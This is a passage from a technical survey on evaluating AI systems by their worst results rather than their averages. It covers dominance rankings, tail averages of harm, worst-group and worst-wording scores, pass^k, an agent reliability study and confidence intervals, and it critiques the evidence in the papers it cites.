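Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, turned dominance into a method for ranking many models. Because strict dominance is rare, they measure how far each pair of systems departs from it:

violation ratio = squared area where the system's curve is lower / total squared area between the two curves

The ratio is 0 if the system dominates the other and 1 if the other dominates it. For first-order dominance, the curves show the percentiles. For second-order dominance, they show the running total of the percentiles from the lowest up to p, which equals the tail average multiplied by p.

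D's first-order violation ratio against C is about 0.05, even though C has the higher percentile at 98% of the shares. Squaring the gaps makes the large one in the worst 2% outweigh the small one elsewhere. D's second-order ratio is about 0.17. Both ratios are below one half, so D ranks ahead of C on either measure. Evaluators therefore get a ranking where strict dominance gives none, but squaring is a choice about how much large gaps should count.

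To test the method, Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics of how closely an answer matched the expected one. They converted each answer's score on each metric to its relative position among all the models' answers, then combined the eight positions into one score with a geometric mean. Finally, they compared each pair of models and merged the results into a ranking with a Borda count.

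| Model | Mean win rate | First-order ranking | Second-order ranking | Second-order ranking of ChatGPT's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Flan-T5 came 6th by mean win rate but last in the second-order ranking. It came 11th or 12th in most of the other dominance rankings, but 8th in one that ranked the models on each metric separately before combining the results. Nitsure and colleagues attribute the difference between the win-rate and dominance rankings to Flan-T5's many very low scores, and use the case to warn against ranking models by win rate.

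The warning is sound, but the experiment used win rates for comparison, not mean scores, so it doesn't show that an ordinary mean would have made the same mistake. The agreement with ChatGPT's ratings is also weaker support than it looks, because the ratings came from another language model rather than from people, and Nitsure and colleagues turned them into a ranking with the same dominance method.

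Converting scores to relative positions also discards some of the information about severity that a tail average should capture. The worst answer gets nearly the same position whether it is slightly or catastrophically worse than the next one. As with other relative scores, the method can show which model has the worse tail, but not whether any tail is acceptable.

In a second test, five models completed about 20,000 prompts ten times each, and an automatic tool scored the completions for toxicity. The first-order and second-order rankings agreed with few exceptions, so considering the tail changed little. Scoring the prompt together with the completion had a larger effect, moving Falcon 40B from 4th of the five to 2nd.

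Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, extended the tests to several metrics at once, accounting for how they vary together. This matters if unsafe answers also tend to be inaccurate. But strict dominance becomes even rarer, because a system has to do at least as well on every metric. Assistant A is better than B on three metrics and worse on safety, so neither can dominate the other.

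### Tail averages of social harm

Abhishek and colleagues used a tail average as the main result of a safety evaluation. They gave 11 language models 901 socially sensitive prompts and measured four dimensions of harm: bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which covers whether the answer is factually sound. Three other language models judged each answer. The researchers combined the judgements into a score h from 0 to 1 for each dimension, where 1 is the most harmful, and then added up the dimensions on a logarithmic scale:

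risk of an answer = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

The risk scale emphasises severe answers. Four mild scores of 0.1 give a risk of 0.42, while a single score of 0.9 gives 2.30 and a single score of 0.99 gives 4.61. The results for each model include the mean risk and the average risk of the worst 5% of prompts (about 46).

| Model | Mean risk | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
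| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The figures published by Abhishek and colleagues don't support their conclusion that models with similar mean risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. The closest match is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose means are almost equal and whose tail averages differ by 8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In every pair whose tail averages differ more than twofold, the means differ at least 2.8-fold.

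The two rankings of the 11 models are also nearly identical, with only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swapping places. The paper presents GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a choice between models that looking at the tail would reverse, but they rank 7th and 8th on both measures.

One reason for the agreement is that the logarithmic scale makes the mean sensitive to severe answers. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total risk and about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. Unlike a mean of pass/fail results, a mean of severity scores can carry much of the same information as a tail average.

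The scale also affects how far apart the tails look. On a combined harm score that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tail average is 0.962 and Llama 3.1 405B's is 0.998. On the logarithmic scale, the averages are 3.50 and 8.40. The researchers add one millionth inside each logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so a dimension with the maximum score of 1 contributes about 13.8. A different small number would change that contribution, and any answers with a maximum score on a dimension would affect the tail average far more than the mean.

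The worst results were more informative than the averages about the causes of harm. Llama 3.3 70B had its highest mean harm score on epistemic reliability, but in its worst 5% of prompts, bias contributed 43.5% of the risk and epistemic reliability only 18.8%. Part of this difference comes from the logarithmic scale. Even so, a developer who looked only at the means would probably work on factual accuracy first and leave most of the worst answers unchanged.

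Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under evaluation. Leaving out any one judge changed the ranking only slightly, but this check would not reveal a bias that all three shared. A model could also lower its risk by refusing to answer. Finally, each model answered each prompt only once.

To find out whether a tail average adds information beyond the mean, researchers need to compare systems that perform equally well on average. The study of ethical reinforcement learning agents does this by pairing agents that earned nearly the same average reward under different training methods and comparing their distributions of violations. Without this matching, a system may have a better tail simply because it is better, or more cautious, overall.

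### Choosing a summary and a tail share

Each summary measures something different. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 professional tasks, describes its headline pass rate as the likelihood that an agent meets all the criteria when run once on a randomly chosen task. Measuring how bad the failures are requires another figure. The table applies the main summaries to C and D.

| Question | Summary | C | D |
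|---|---|---|---|
| What does a random conversation score on average? | Mean | 0.931 | 0.920 |
| How good is a typical conversation? | Median or interquartile mean | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| What score do at least 95% of conversations reach? | 5th percentile | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| How good are the worst 5% on average? | Tail average | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| How far do conversations fall short of 0.90 on average? | Optimality gap | 0.018 | 0 |
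| How often does a conversation score below 0.50? | Failure rate | 2% | 0% |
| What was the worst result in the test? | Minimum | 0 | 0.92 |

For most deployment decisions, the mean, a tail average and a failure rate are a good combination because they cover overall performance and the severity and frequency of failures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* similarly reports the mean, the minimum, the average of the worst 20% of runs and the share of runs that score above 0.9.

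The evaluator still has to choose the tail share, and the best guide is how the system will be used. A share of 5% covers one conversation in 20, which a daily user would encounter often. If a company worries about failures that occur in one conversation in 1,000, averaging the worst 5% mixes each failure with 49 ordinary results. A share close to the highest failure rate the company can tolerate keeps the failures visible.

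The size of the test limits how small a share of the worst results can usefully be averaged. In a test of 62 tasks, rounding up, the worst 10% is seven tasks and the worst 1% is one, so the tail average at 1% is just the worst result. More runs help, but *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that estimating a tail average accurately can take many complete runs, each with several calls to a language model. It proposes concentrating the calls on the steps that most affect the estimated severity of the worst runs.

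Results can depend on the chosen pass mark or tail share. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by the share of tasks they passed in all three attempts, with a pass mark of 0.75. Raising the pass mark to 0.80 produced a ranking close to the original (Kendall's tau of 0.93), but raising it to 0.90 reduced the agreement to 0.74. The tail share mattered less in *SHARP*, where moving from the worst 5% to the worst 10% or 2.5% reversed only one of the 55 pairs each time. Calculating results for two or three tail shares is an easy way to check whether the choice matters.

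Evaluators should write down the main share before they see any results, and report the others as checks. Otherwise, C's developer could wait for the scores and then report the 5th percentile or a tail average at 70%, both of which put C ahead of D. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, set criteria in advance for claims about the shape of a tail, and those criteria caught three kinds of false positive that would have been published after an ordinary analysis. Evaluators should also publish the full score distribution so that readers can calculate the figure for any share.

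## Worst results across groups, prompt wordings and repeated runs

The full distribution of assistant C's 1,000 scores shows 20 severe failures. It doesn't show whose conversations they were, how the customers phrased their requests, or whether a second attempt would have gone better. To find out, an evaluator has to separate the scores by group, wording and run, and look at the worst results in each.

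### The worst group

The worst-group score is the lowest average among a stated set of groups:

worst-group score = minimum over groups of (mean score on the group's items)

Suppose C's conversations come from 20 groups of customers, with 50 conversations each. If every group had one failure, each would average 0.931, so the worst-group score would equal the overall mean. If all 20 failures were in one group, that group would average 0.57 and the others 0.95, but the overall mean would be the same. The worst-group score therefore reveals failures concentrated in one of the stated groups, but not failures spread evenly across them.

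Building on earlier work on worst-group performance, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets that test how well models cope when conditions differ from those in training. In one dataset, models sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. In the paper's example, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa, which has far fewer images in the dataset. The paper reports the lower figure as the score.

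One evaluation of toxicity filters uses online comments that mention any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. For each identity, it measures accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments, then takes the lowest of the 16 results. Separating them matters because a filter that flagged every comment mentioning Christians would catch all the toxic ones but get every harmless one wrong.

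Reporting the lowest group score makes less sense when each group is one person. Another WILDS dataset has product reviews by thousands of users, and one person with unusual reviews could determine the lowest score. Koh and colleagues therefore calculate the model's accuracy for each user and report the 10th percentile, which the model matches or exceeds for about nine users in ten. As with C's conversations, the percentile does not depend on how badly the model does for the users below it.

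*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of how models learn misleading patterns, calls worst-group accuracy the most common measure of robustness to them. The survey's formula for this measure counts wrong predictions instead of right ones, apparently by mistake, so anyone who copied it would report the error rate of the best group. The survey also lists the plain average of the groups' accuracies, which gives a small group as much weight as a large one but still lets good results for one group offset bad results for another.

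### The trap of small groups

The lowest of many scores is low partly by chance. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 0.90 in each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 items per group. The standard deviation of one group's observed score is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 50), or about 0.04, and the lowest observed score will typically be about 0.82. In about two out of five such tests, at least one group will score 0.80 or less, even though the system's true accuracy is the same in every group.

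The effect grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of items per group. The table shows the median of the lowest observed score when true accuracy is 0.90 in every group.

| Number of groups | Items per group | Typical lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.88 |

A developer who reports results for 100 groups will therefore look worse than one who reports five, even if their systems are identical. Percentiles over users have the same problem. If every user has 20 conversations and the true accuracy is 0.90 for all of them, the 10th percentile of the observed accuracies is about 0.80.

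Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the groups before they see any results. Someone who splits the results by age, language, region and device until one group looks bad has in effect tested a hundred groups, and should compare that group's score with 0.78 instead of 0.90. Evaluators can also retest the lowest group on new items. If its low score was bad luck, the new score will probably be close to 0.90.

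A third remedy is a pooled estimate, which moves each group's score towards the overall mean:

pooled estimate = overall mean + k × (group's score − overall mean)

k = v / (v + p(1 − p)/n)

Here v is the variance of the true accuracies between groups, p is the overall accuracy and n is the number of items in the group. To estimate v, the evaluator takes the variance of the observed group scores and subtracts the part due to chance, p(1 − p)/n. If all groups have the same true accuracy, the estimate of v is close to zero and every pooled estimate is close to 0.90. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.04, k is 0.47, and the pooled estimate for a group that scored 0.82 is 0.86.

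Pooling can also hide a real problem. With the same k, a group of 50 that scored 0.70 would get an estimate of 0.81. But if all 20 groups truly had an accuracy of 0.90, a score that low would turn up in fewer than one test in 100, so the group probably does get worse service. Developers have often neglected small groups, so the evaluator should publish the raw score and the group's size alongside the pooled figure, and collect more items for any group that looks bad. Merging small groups into larger ones also reduces noise, but the larger group's average can hide a failure that affects only one of them.

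### Better models that do worse on part of the data

Groups chosen in advance may not be the ones that matter. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an algorithm, OODSelect, to look for the ones that do. Studies commonly find that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually also have higher accuracy on data from elsewhere. The researchers wanted to know whether this holds throughout the new data or only on average.

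1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and measure their accuracy on held-out data from the same source.
2. Run all the models on data from a new source, such as another hospital, and record which examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset of the new examples, of a fixed size, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data have lower accuracy on the subset.
4. Check the result with models that played no part in choosing the subset.

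In the chest X-ray test, 1,800 models were trained on images from four collections to detect whether an image showed any medical finding, then tested on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the old data and on the new data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the old data tended to have lower accuracy on the subset. The strong positive trend overall must therefore come from the remaining images, about a quarter of the collection.

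The largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 made up 6% of a set of sketches, 25–40% of slides of tissue from two hospitals, and about half of a set of online comments. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just collections of hard or mislabelled examples. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers chose the subset with one family of models and checked it with another, but their conclusions held.

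Identifying what the examples in a subset have in common is harder. The chest X-rays came with patient data, which showed that models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. Most of the other datasets had no such data. The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but the descriptions were too inconsistent to rely on.

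The study gives good evidence that the model with the best average can be a worse choice for a large part of the data. It does not quite support the claim by Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency among hundreds of models, so the best model overall could still rank in the middle on the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive trend "is often" a product of aggregation, but softened this to "can be" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

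The result is also limited because the researchers held out models for the final check, but not images. The check shows that similar models share a weakness on these images, but not that the same would happen with new patients at the same hospital. In addition, when the researchers tested models that handle both images and text, without training them for the task, better models also did better on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues don't consider this proof of robustness, because such models may have seen the public datasets in training. Still, it is unclear how far the finding applies to the general-purpose models that people now use most.

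### Different wordings of the same request

An evaluator can calculate the worst result over wordings in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a test has two questions and two instruction templates. The system gets only question 1 right with template 1 and only question 2 right with template 2.

worst template = minimum over templates of (mean over questions) = 0.50

average of the worst = mean over questions of (minimum over templates) = 0

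The score for the worst template is useful to a developer who has to pick one template for all tasks. The average of each task's worst score across templates is more relevant to users who phrase each request in their own way, because any of them might happen to use the wording that scores worst on their task. This average can never be higher than the score for the worst template.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested ChatGPT and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on eleven versions of each request, the original and ten paraphrases. It recorded each model's worst, best and average result for each request, then averaged each of these measures over all requests. Larger models had better average results but were no more robust to changes of wording.

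*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) used a benchmark of paraphrased requests to compare ways of training models to be less sensitive to wording. One existing method penalises a model during training when its answers to paraphrases diverge. In comparisons with another model's answers, a model trained this way had an average win rate of 11.64%, with 37.76% on the best wording of each request and 3.09% on the worst.

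Chance may explain part of these gaps, just as it can pull down the lowest of 20 group scores. Suppose a system passes each request 90% of the time, whatever the wording. The probability that it passes all eleven versions of a request is 0.9¹¹, or 31%, so its worst-wording score would be 0.31 and its best-wording score almost 1. To find out how much the wording matters, the evaluator should also run one wording eleven times and compare the two gaps.

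A low percentile over wordings depends less on a single unlucky result. With 100 templates, the 5th percentile is the fifth-lowest template score. But 100 templates and 1,000 questions require 100,000 runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores over templates, including its percentiles, from a limited number of runs. The simplest version uses a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and describes each result with two numbers:

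probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a is how well the system does with the template and b is how hard the question is. Each run then provides information about every other run that shares its template or its question, much as pooling does for groups. More elaborate versions also use the text of the templates. Fine-tuning a language model to represent that text improved some estimates of extreme percentiles further, but it takes a lot of evaluation data, so the paper recommends an off-the-shelf model in most cases.

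The Rasch model assumes that a bad template lowers the odds of success by the same factor on every question. A template that works well in general but fails badly on three particular questions doesn't fit that assumption, and its estimated score would barely reflect those failures. The wording of the grader's instructions can matter too. The PromptEval paper also applied its method to 100 variations of the prompt given to a language model acting as a judge.

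For newer models, the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues has results on wording, with the following score:

prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrased instructions / accuracy on the original instructions

The score cannot exceed 1, even if the paraphrases work better than the originals. Robustness to wording varied a lot among the 15 models, and the latest ones were generally a little better than their predecessors. However, the formula averages over paraphrases, so the score can show that wording affects a model's accuracy but not how low accuracy falls with the worst wording. Suppose an agent has 80% accuracy on the original instructions. Its robustness is 0.90 if its accuracy is 72% on each of five sets of paraphrases, but also if its accuracy is 80% on four sets and 40% on the fifth.

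### One success in k runs, or k successes in k runs

When an agent attempts the same task several times, two measures describe opposite extremes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For a task on which each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator calculates these for each task and averages over tasks. Two agents with the same mean success rate can have very different results.

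| | Mean success rate | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.43 |
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An agent with a mean of 0.90 can have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90. In the example from GDP.pdf in the first section, a model would have a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 20% if it solved the same 20 of 100 tasks on all five attempts, but a pass@5 of 100% and a pass^5 of 0% if it solved each task exactly once.

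Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a good result. A programmer with reliable automatic tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. When an agent issues refunds or changes bookings, nobody can pick the best of eight runs because each has already taken effect, so pass^k is closer to what matters. Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between tools whose output a person reviews and agents whose output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

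Estimating either measure takes some care. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, raising c/n to the power k gives too high a figure for pass^k on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10 = 0.60, whereas 0.8² is 0.64. The formula also requires at least k runs. Five runs per task can't give an estimate of pass^8 unless the evaluator makes assumptions about the three missing runs.

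Like the mean success rate, pass^k does not depend on how severe the failures are. It also falls as k rises if an agent succeeds on only some runs of a task, so pass^k figures are comparable only at the same k.

### The agent reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the most detailed recent study of variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

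The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions and also tested each model with paraphrased instructions, changed data formats and tool names, and a 20% chance of tool faults such as failed connections. The agent rated its own confidence after each task. The researchers calculated twelve metrics from these runs and ratings.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take the actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
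| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, with changed formats and with paraphrases, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether successes get higher confidence than failures, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, and the severity of violations in the others |

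The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety. For outcomes, the consistency formula is

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and close to 0 if about half succeed. An agent that fails every task every time is therefore perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only next to accuracy.

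With only five runs, this formula tends to overestimate consistency, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 0.5 probability of succeeding on each task should score 0 but will score about 0.20 on average. An agent with a 0.9 probability should score 0.64 but will average about 0.71. This bias, which is larger for less consistent agents, strengthens the finding that outcome consistency was low for all 15 models.

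Reliability improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but they acknowledge other possible reasons, such as differences in difficulty.

Agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many were sensitive to rephrased prompts. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Costs also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, and were less predictable on harder tasks.

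Recent models clearly improved in other ways. They broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. The most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. Even perfectly calibrated confidence ratings may not help a user decide which results to check, as when an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence. The ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

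Errors in a test can distort these measurements. On all 50 τ-bench tasks, including the faulty ones, the agents had lower accuracy and most looked less predictable, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty ones didn't reliably improve consistency or robustness, so wrong answer keys can't explain the low consistency.

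The Brier score, the only metric that counts towards the overall predictability score, depends on accuracy, although the researchers intend their metrics to be independent of it. It equals 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent with 95% accuracy that always reports 100% confidence scores 0.95, while one with 60% accuracy that always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76, even though its confidence matches its accuracy. Rising accuracy should therefore have raised the overall score somewhat, which makes the score's slow rise more striking.

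Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that models will become reliable without separate attention once they are good enough. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests. They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use.

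The study covers only two benchmarks, and the researchers tested each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Other scaffolds might give different results. The language model that judged rule violations may have made mistakes. Agents may be even less consistent in ordinary use, when random word sampling is turned on. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The trend over time is more convincing than the exact position of any one model.

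Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, asks the US standards agency NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of agent evaluation. The draft guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That is reasonable for estimating a mean, since adding new items usually reduces uncertainty more than repeating old ones, but only repeated runs can show whether an agent would succeed twice on the same task. The comment relies on an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models, so it isn't independent support for the findings.

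### A stricter success rate

An evaluator can also demand more reliability by requiring a higher success rate before counting a task as within a model's ability. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses success rates of 50% and 80%. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length it completes 80% of the time.

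The difference between the two depends on how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. A simple curve for this is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the decline. Take an invented model with h = 4 hours and b = 1. Its 80% horizon is one hour, its 95% horizon is about 13 minutes and its 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. The headline figure of four hours would badly mislead a company that needs the work done right 99 times in 100. Very high success levels are also harder to measure, because they depend on a handful of failures on short tasks and on the curve having the right shape.

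An 80% time horizon is stricter than a 50% one, but it is still an average over tasks. On tasks of that horizon's length, a model may complete every task 80% of the time or always complete the same 80% of tasks. Unlike a time horizon, pass^k distinguishes these cases.

### Tested cases and deliberate search

The worst result in a fixed set of groups, wordings or runs is only the worst one observed, and untested cases may be worse. Suppose 1% of all natural wordings of a request make an assistant fail. A test of ten randomly chosen wordings has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Someone who keeps trying random wordings has a more than 99% chance of finding a failure within 500 attempts, and a search that uses earlier results to choose the next wording may need far fewer. An ordinary customer who phrases the request once still faces a 1% risk, but across many customers that adds up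 to many failures.

Ordinary variation and deliberate attack therefore need different tests. Rabanser and colleagues excluded attacks from their study, so a high robustness score doesn't indicate how an agent would respond to a user trying to make it misbehave. The AILuminate results mentioned earlier, in which every model became less safe under attack, show how large the difference can be.

A search has the opposite weakness, because it shows that a failure exists but not how common it is. It can also find failures that mean very little. If a model is right on 90% of images, an evaluator can select the other 10% and report zero accuracy. The MIT subsets are more informative because they also predicted the results of models that weren't used to select them. An evaluator who searches for and finds a group or wording with poor results should confirm the finding on new items before drawing conclusions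 about how the system handles it.

Neither approach establishes the true worst case. A fixed set leaves out everything its designers didn't think of, and a search that finds nothing may have stopped too early or looked in the wrong place. A search result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the search made, what it was allowed to change and what information about the system it used. A claim that none of 10,000 wordings broke an assistant's safeguards is much weaker if one paraphrasing model produced them all than if skilled attackers wrote them after studying the assistant's earlier refusals.

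## Uncertainty intervals for means, percentiles and failure rates

A test that finds no failures may have been too small to find any, and a group's low score may be bad luck. Evaluators use confidence intervals to work out how much of a result could be due to chance.

### What an interval covers

Suppose 1,000 evaluators each test assistant C on their own random sample of 1,000 conversations and calculate a 95% confidence interval for its mean score. If the method works, about 950 of the intervals will contain C's true mean, which is the average C would score over an unlimited supply of such conversations. No evaluator can tell whether their own interval is one of them. The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true mean, not the probability that a particular interval does.

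A Bayesian credible interval gives the probability that the true value lies within it, but it requires a prior, an assumption about how plausible each value was before the test.

A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Researchers can measure it by simulating tests in which they know the true value. If a method's 95% intervals have a coverage of only 80%, they are too narrow.

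### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

The right interval also depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on all questions similar enough to have been included.

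A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why the two need different intervals. If a system answers n questions K times each, then

variance of the mean score = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between questions, meaning how much the system's chance of success differs from one question to another, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so B drops out and only W/K remains.

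Suppose a test has 100 questions and the system's chances of success on them are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6.

| Runs per question | 95% interval for benchmark accuracy | 95% interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.080 | ±0.098 |
| 5 | ±0.036 | ±0.067 |
| 20 | ±0.018 | ±0.059 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±0.057 |

More runs can make benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but only more questions can narrow the other interval below ±0.057.

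Treating every run as a separate question is a common mistake. In the GDP.pdf example from the first section, a model passes 100 of 500 runs because it solves the same 20 of 100 tasks on all five attempts. The formula for 500 independent results gives 0.20 ± 0.035. But repeating the tasks added no information about how the model would do on others, so the interval for generalized accuracy depends on the 100 tasks and is 0.20 ± 0.078.

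Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the ordinary standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on new questions) but intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, a leaderboard could correctly report that one model beat the other on the benchmark's questions, but a buyer would have no firm grounds to expect the same result on new ones.

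The researchers also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version has the same form as the Rasch model in the previous section, but its ability term measures how well each system does overall instead of how well one system does with each template. It also assumes that question difficulties are random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve. The model is called "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed and difficulties as random. It uses all the systems' answers to a question to estimate that question's difficulty, and this extra information further narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy.

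Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, but less between runs of the same question, than on the logic task. Tasks with the same mean can therefore differ in how well success on one run predicts success on the next. For GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels.

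The narrower intervals from mixed models depend on the extra assumptions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them, but a bell curve might fit the difficulty of most questions well and still miss a few that one system always fails. Mixed models therefore help estimate an average more precisely but are much less useful for catching rare failures.

### The interval around a mean

The standard error, s / √n in the first section's formula for the interval around a mean, is the typical distance between a sample mean and the true mean. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends publishing it with every score. C's scores have a standard deviation of 0.133, so the standard error over 1,000 conversations is 0.0042 and the interval is 0.931 ± 0.008, or 0.923 to 0.939.

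All of C's conversations scored either 0.95 or 0, so none scored between 0.923 and 0.939. A narrow interval around a mean gives no information about the tail, and running a larger test doesn't change that. With 100,000 conversations and the same failure rate, the interval would shrink to ±0.0008, but C would have lost the records of 2,000 customers.

Running each question more than once narrows the interval, but only to a limit. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per question instead of one cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against reducing the randomness in the model's word sampling to narrow the interval. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread, a model with no randomness would always get half the questions right and the other half wrong. The variance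 between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs could no longer narrow the interval. The evaluator would also be testing a different system from the one people use.

### Related items

The formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or translate each question into several languages, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

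clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − mean)(sⱼ − mean))

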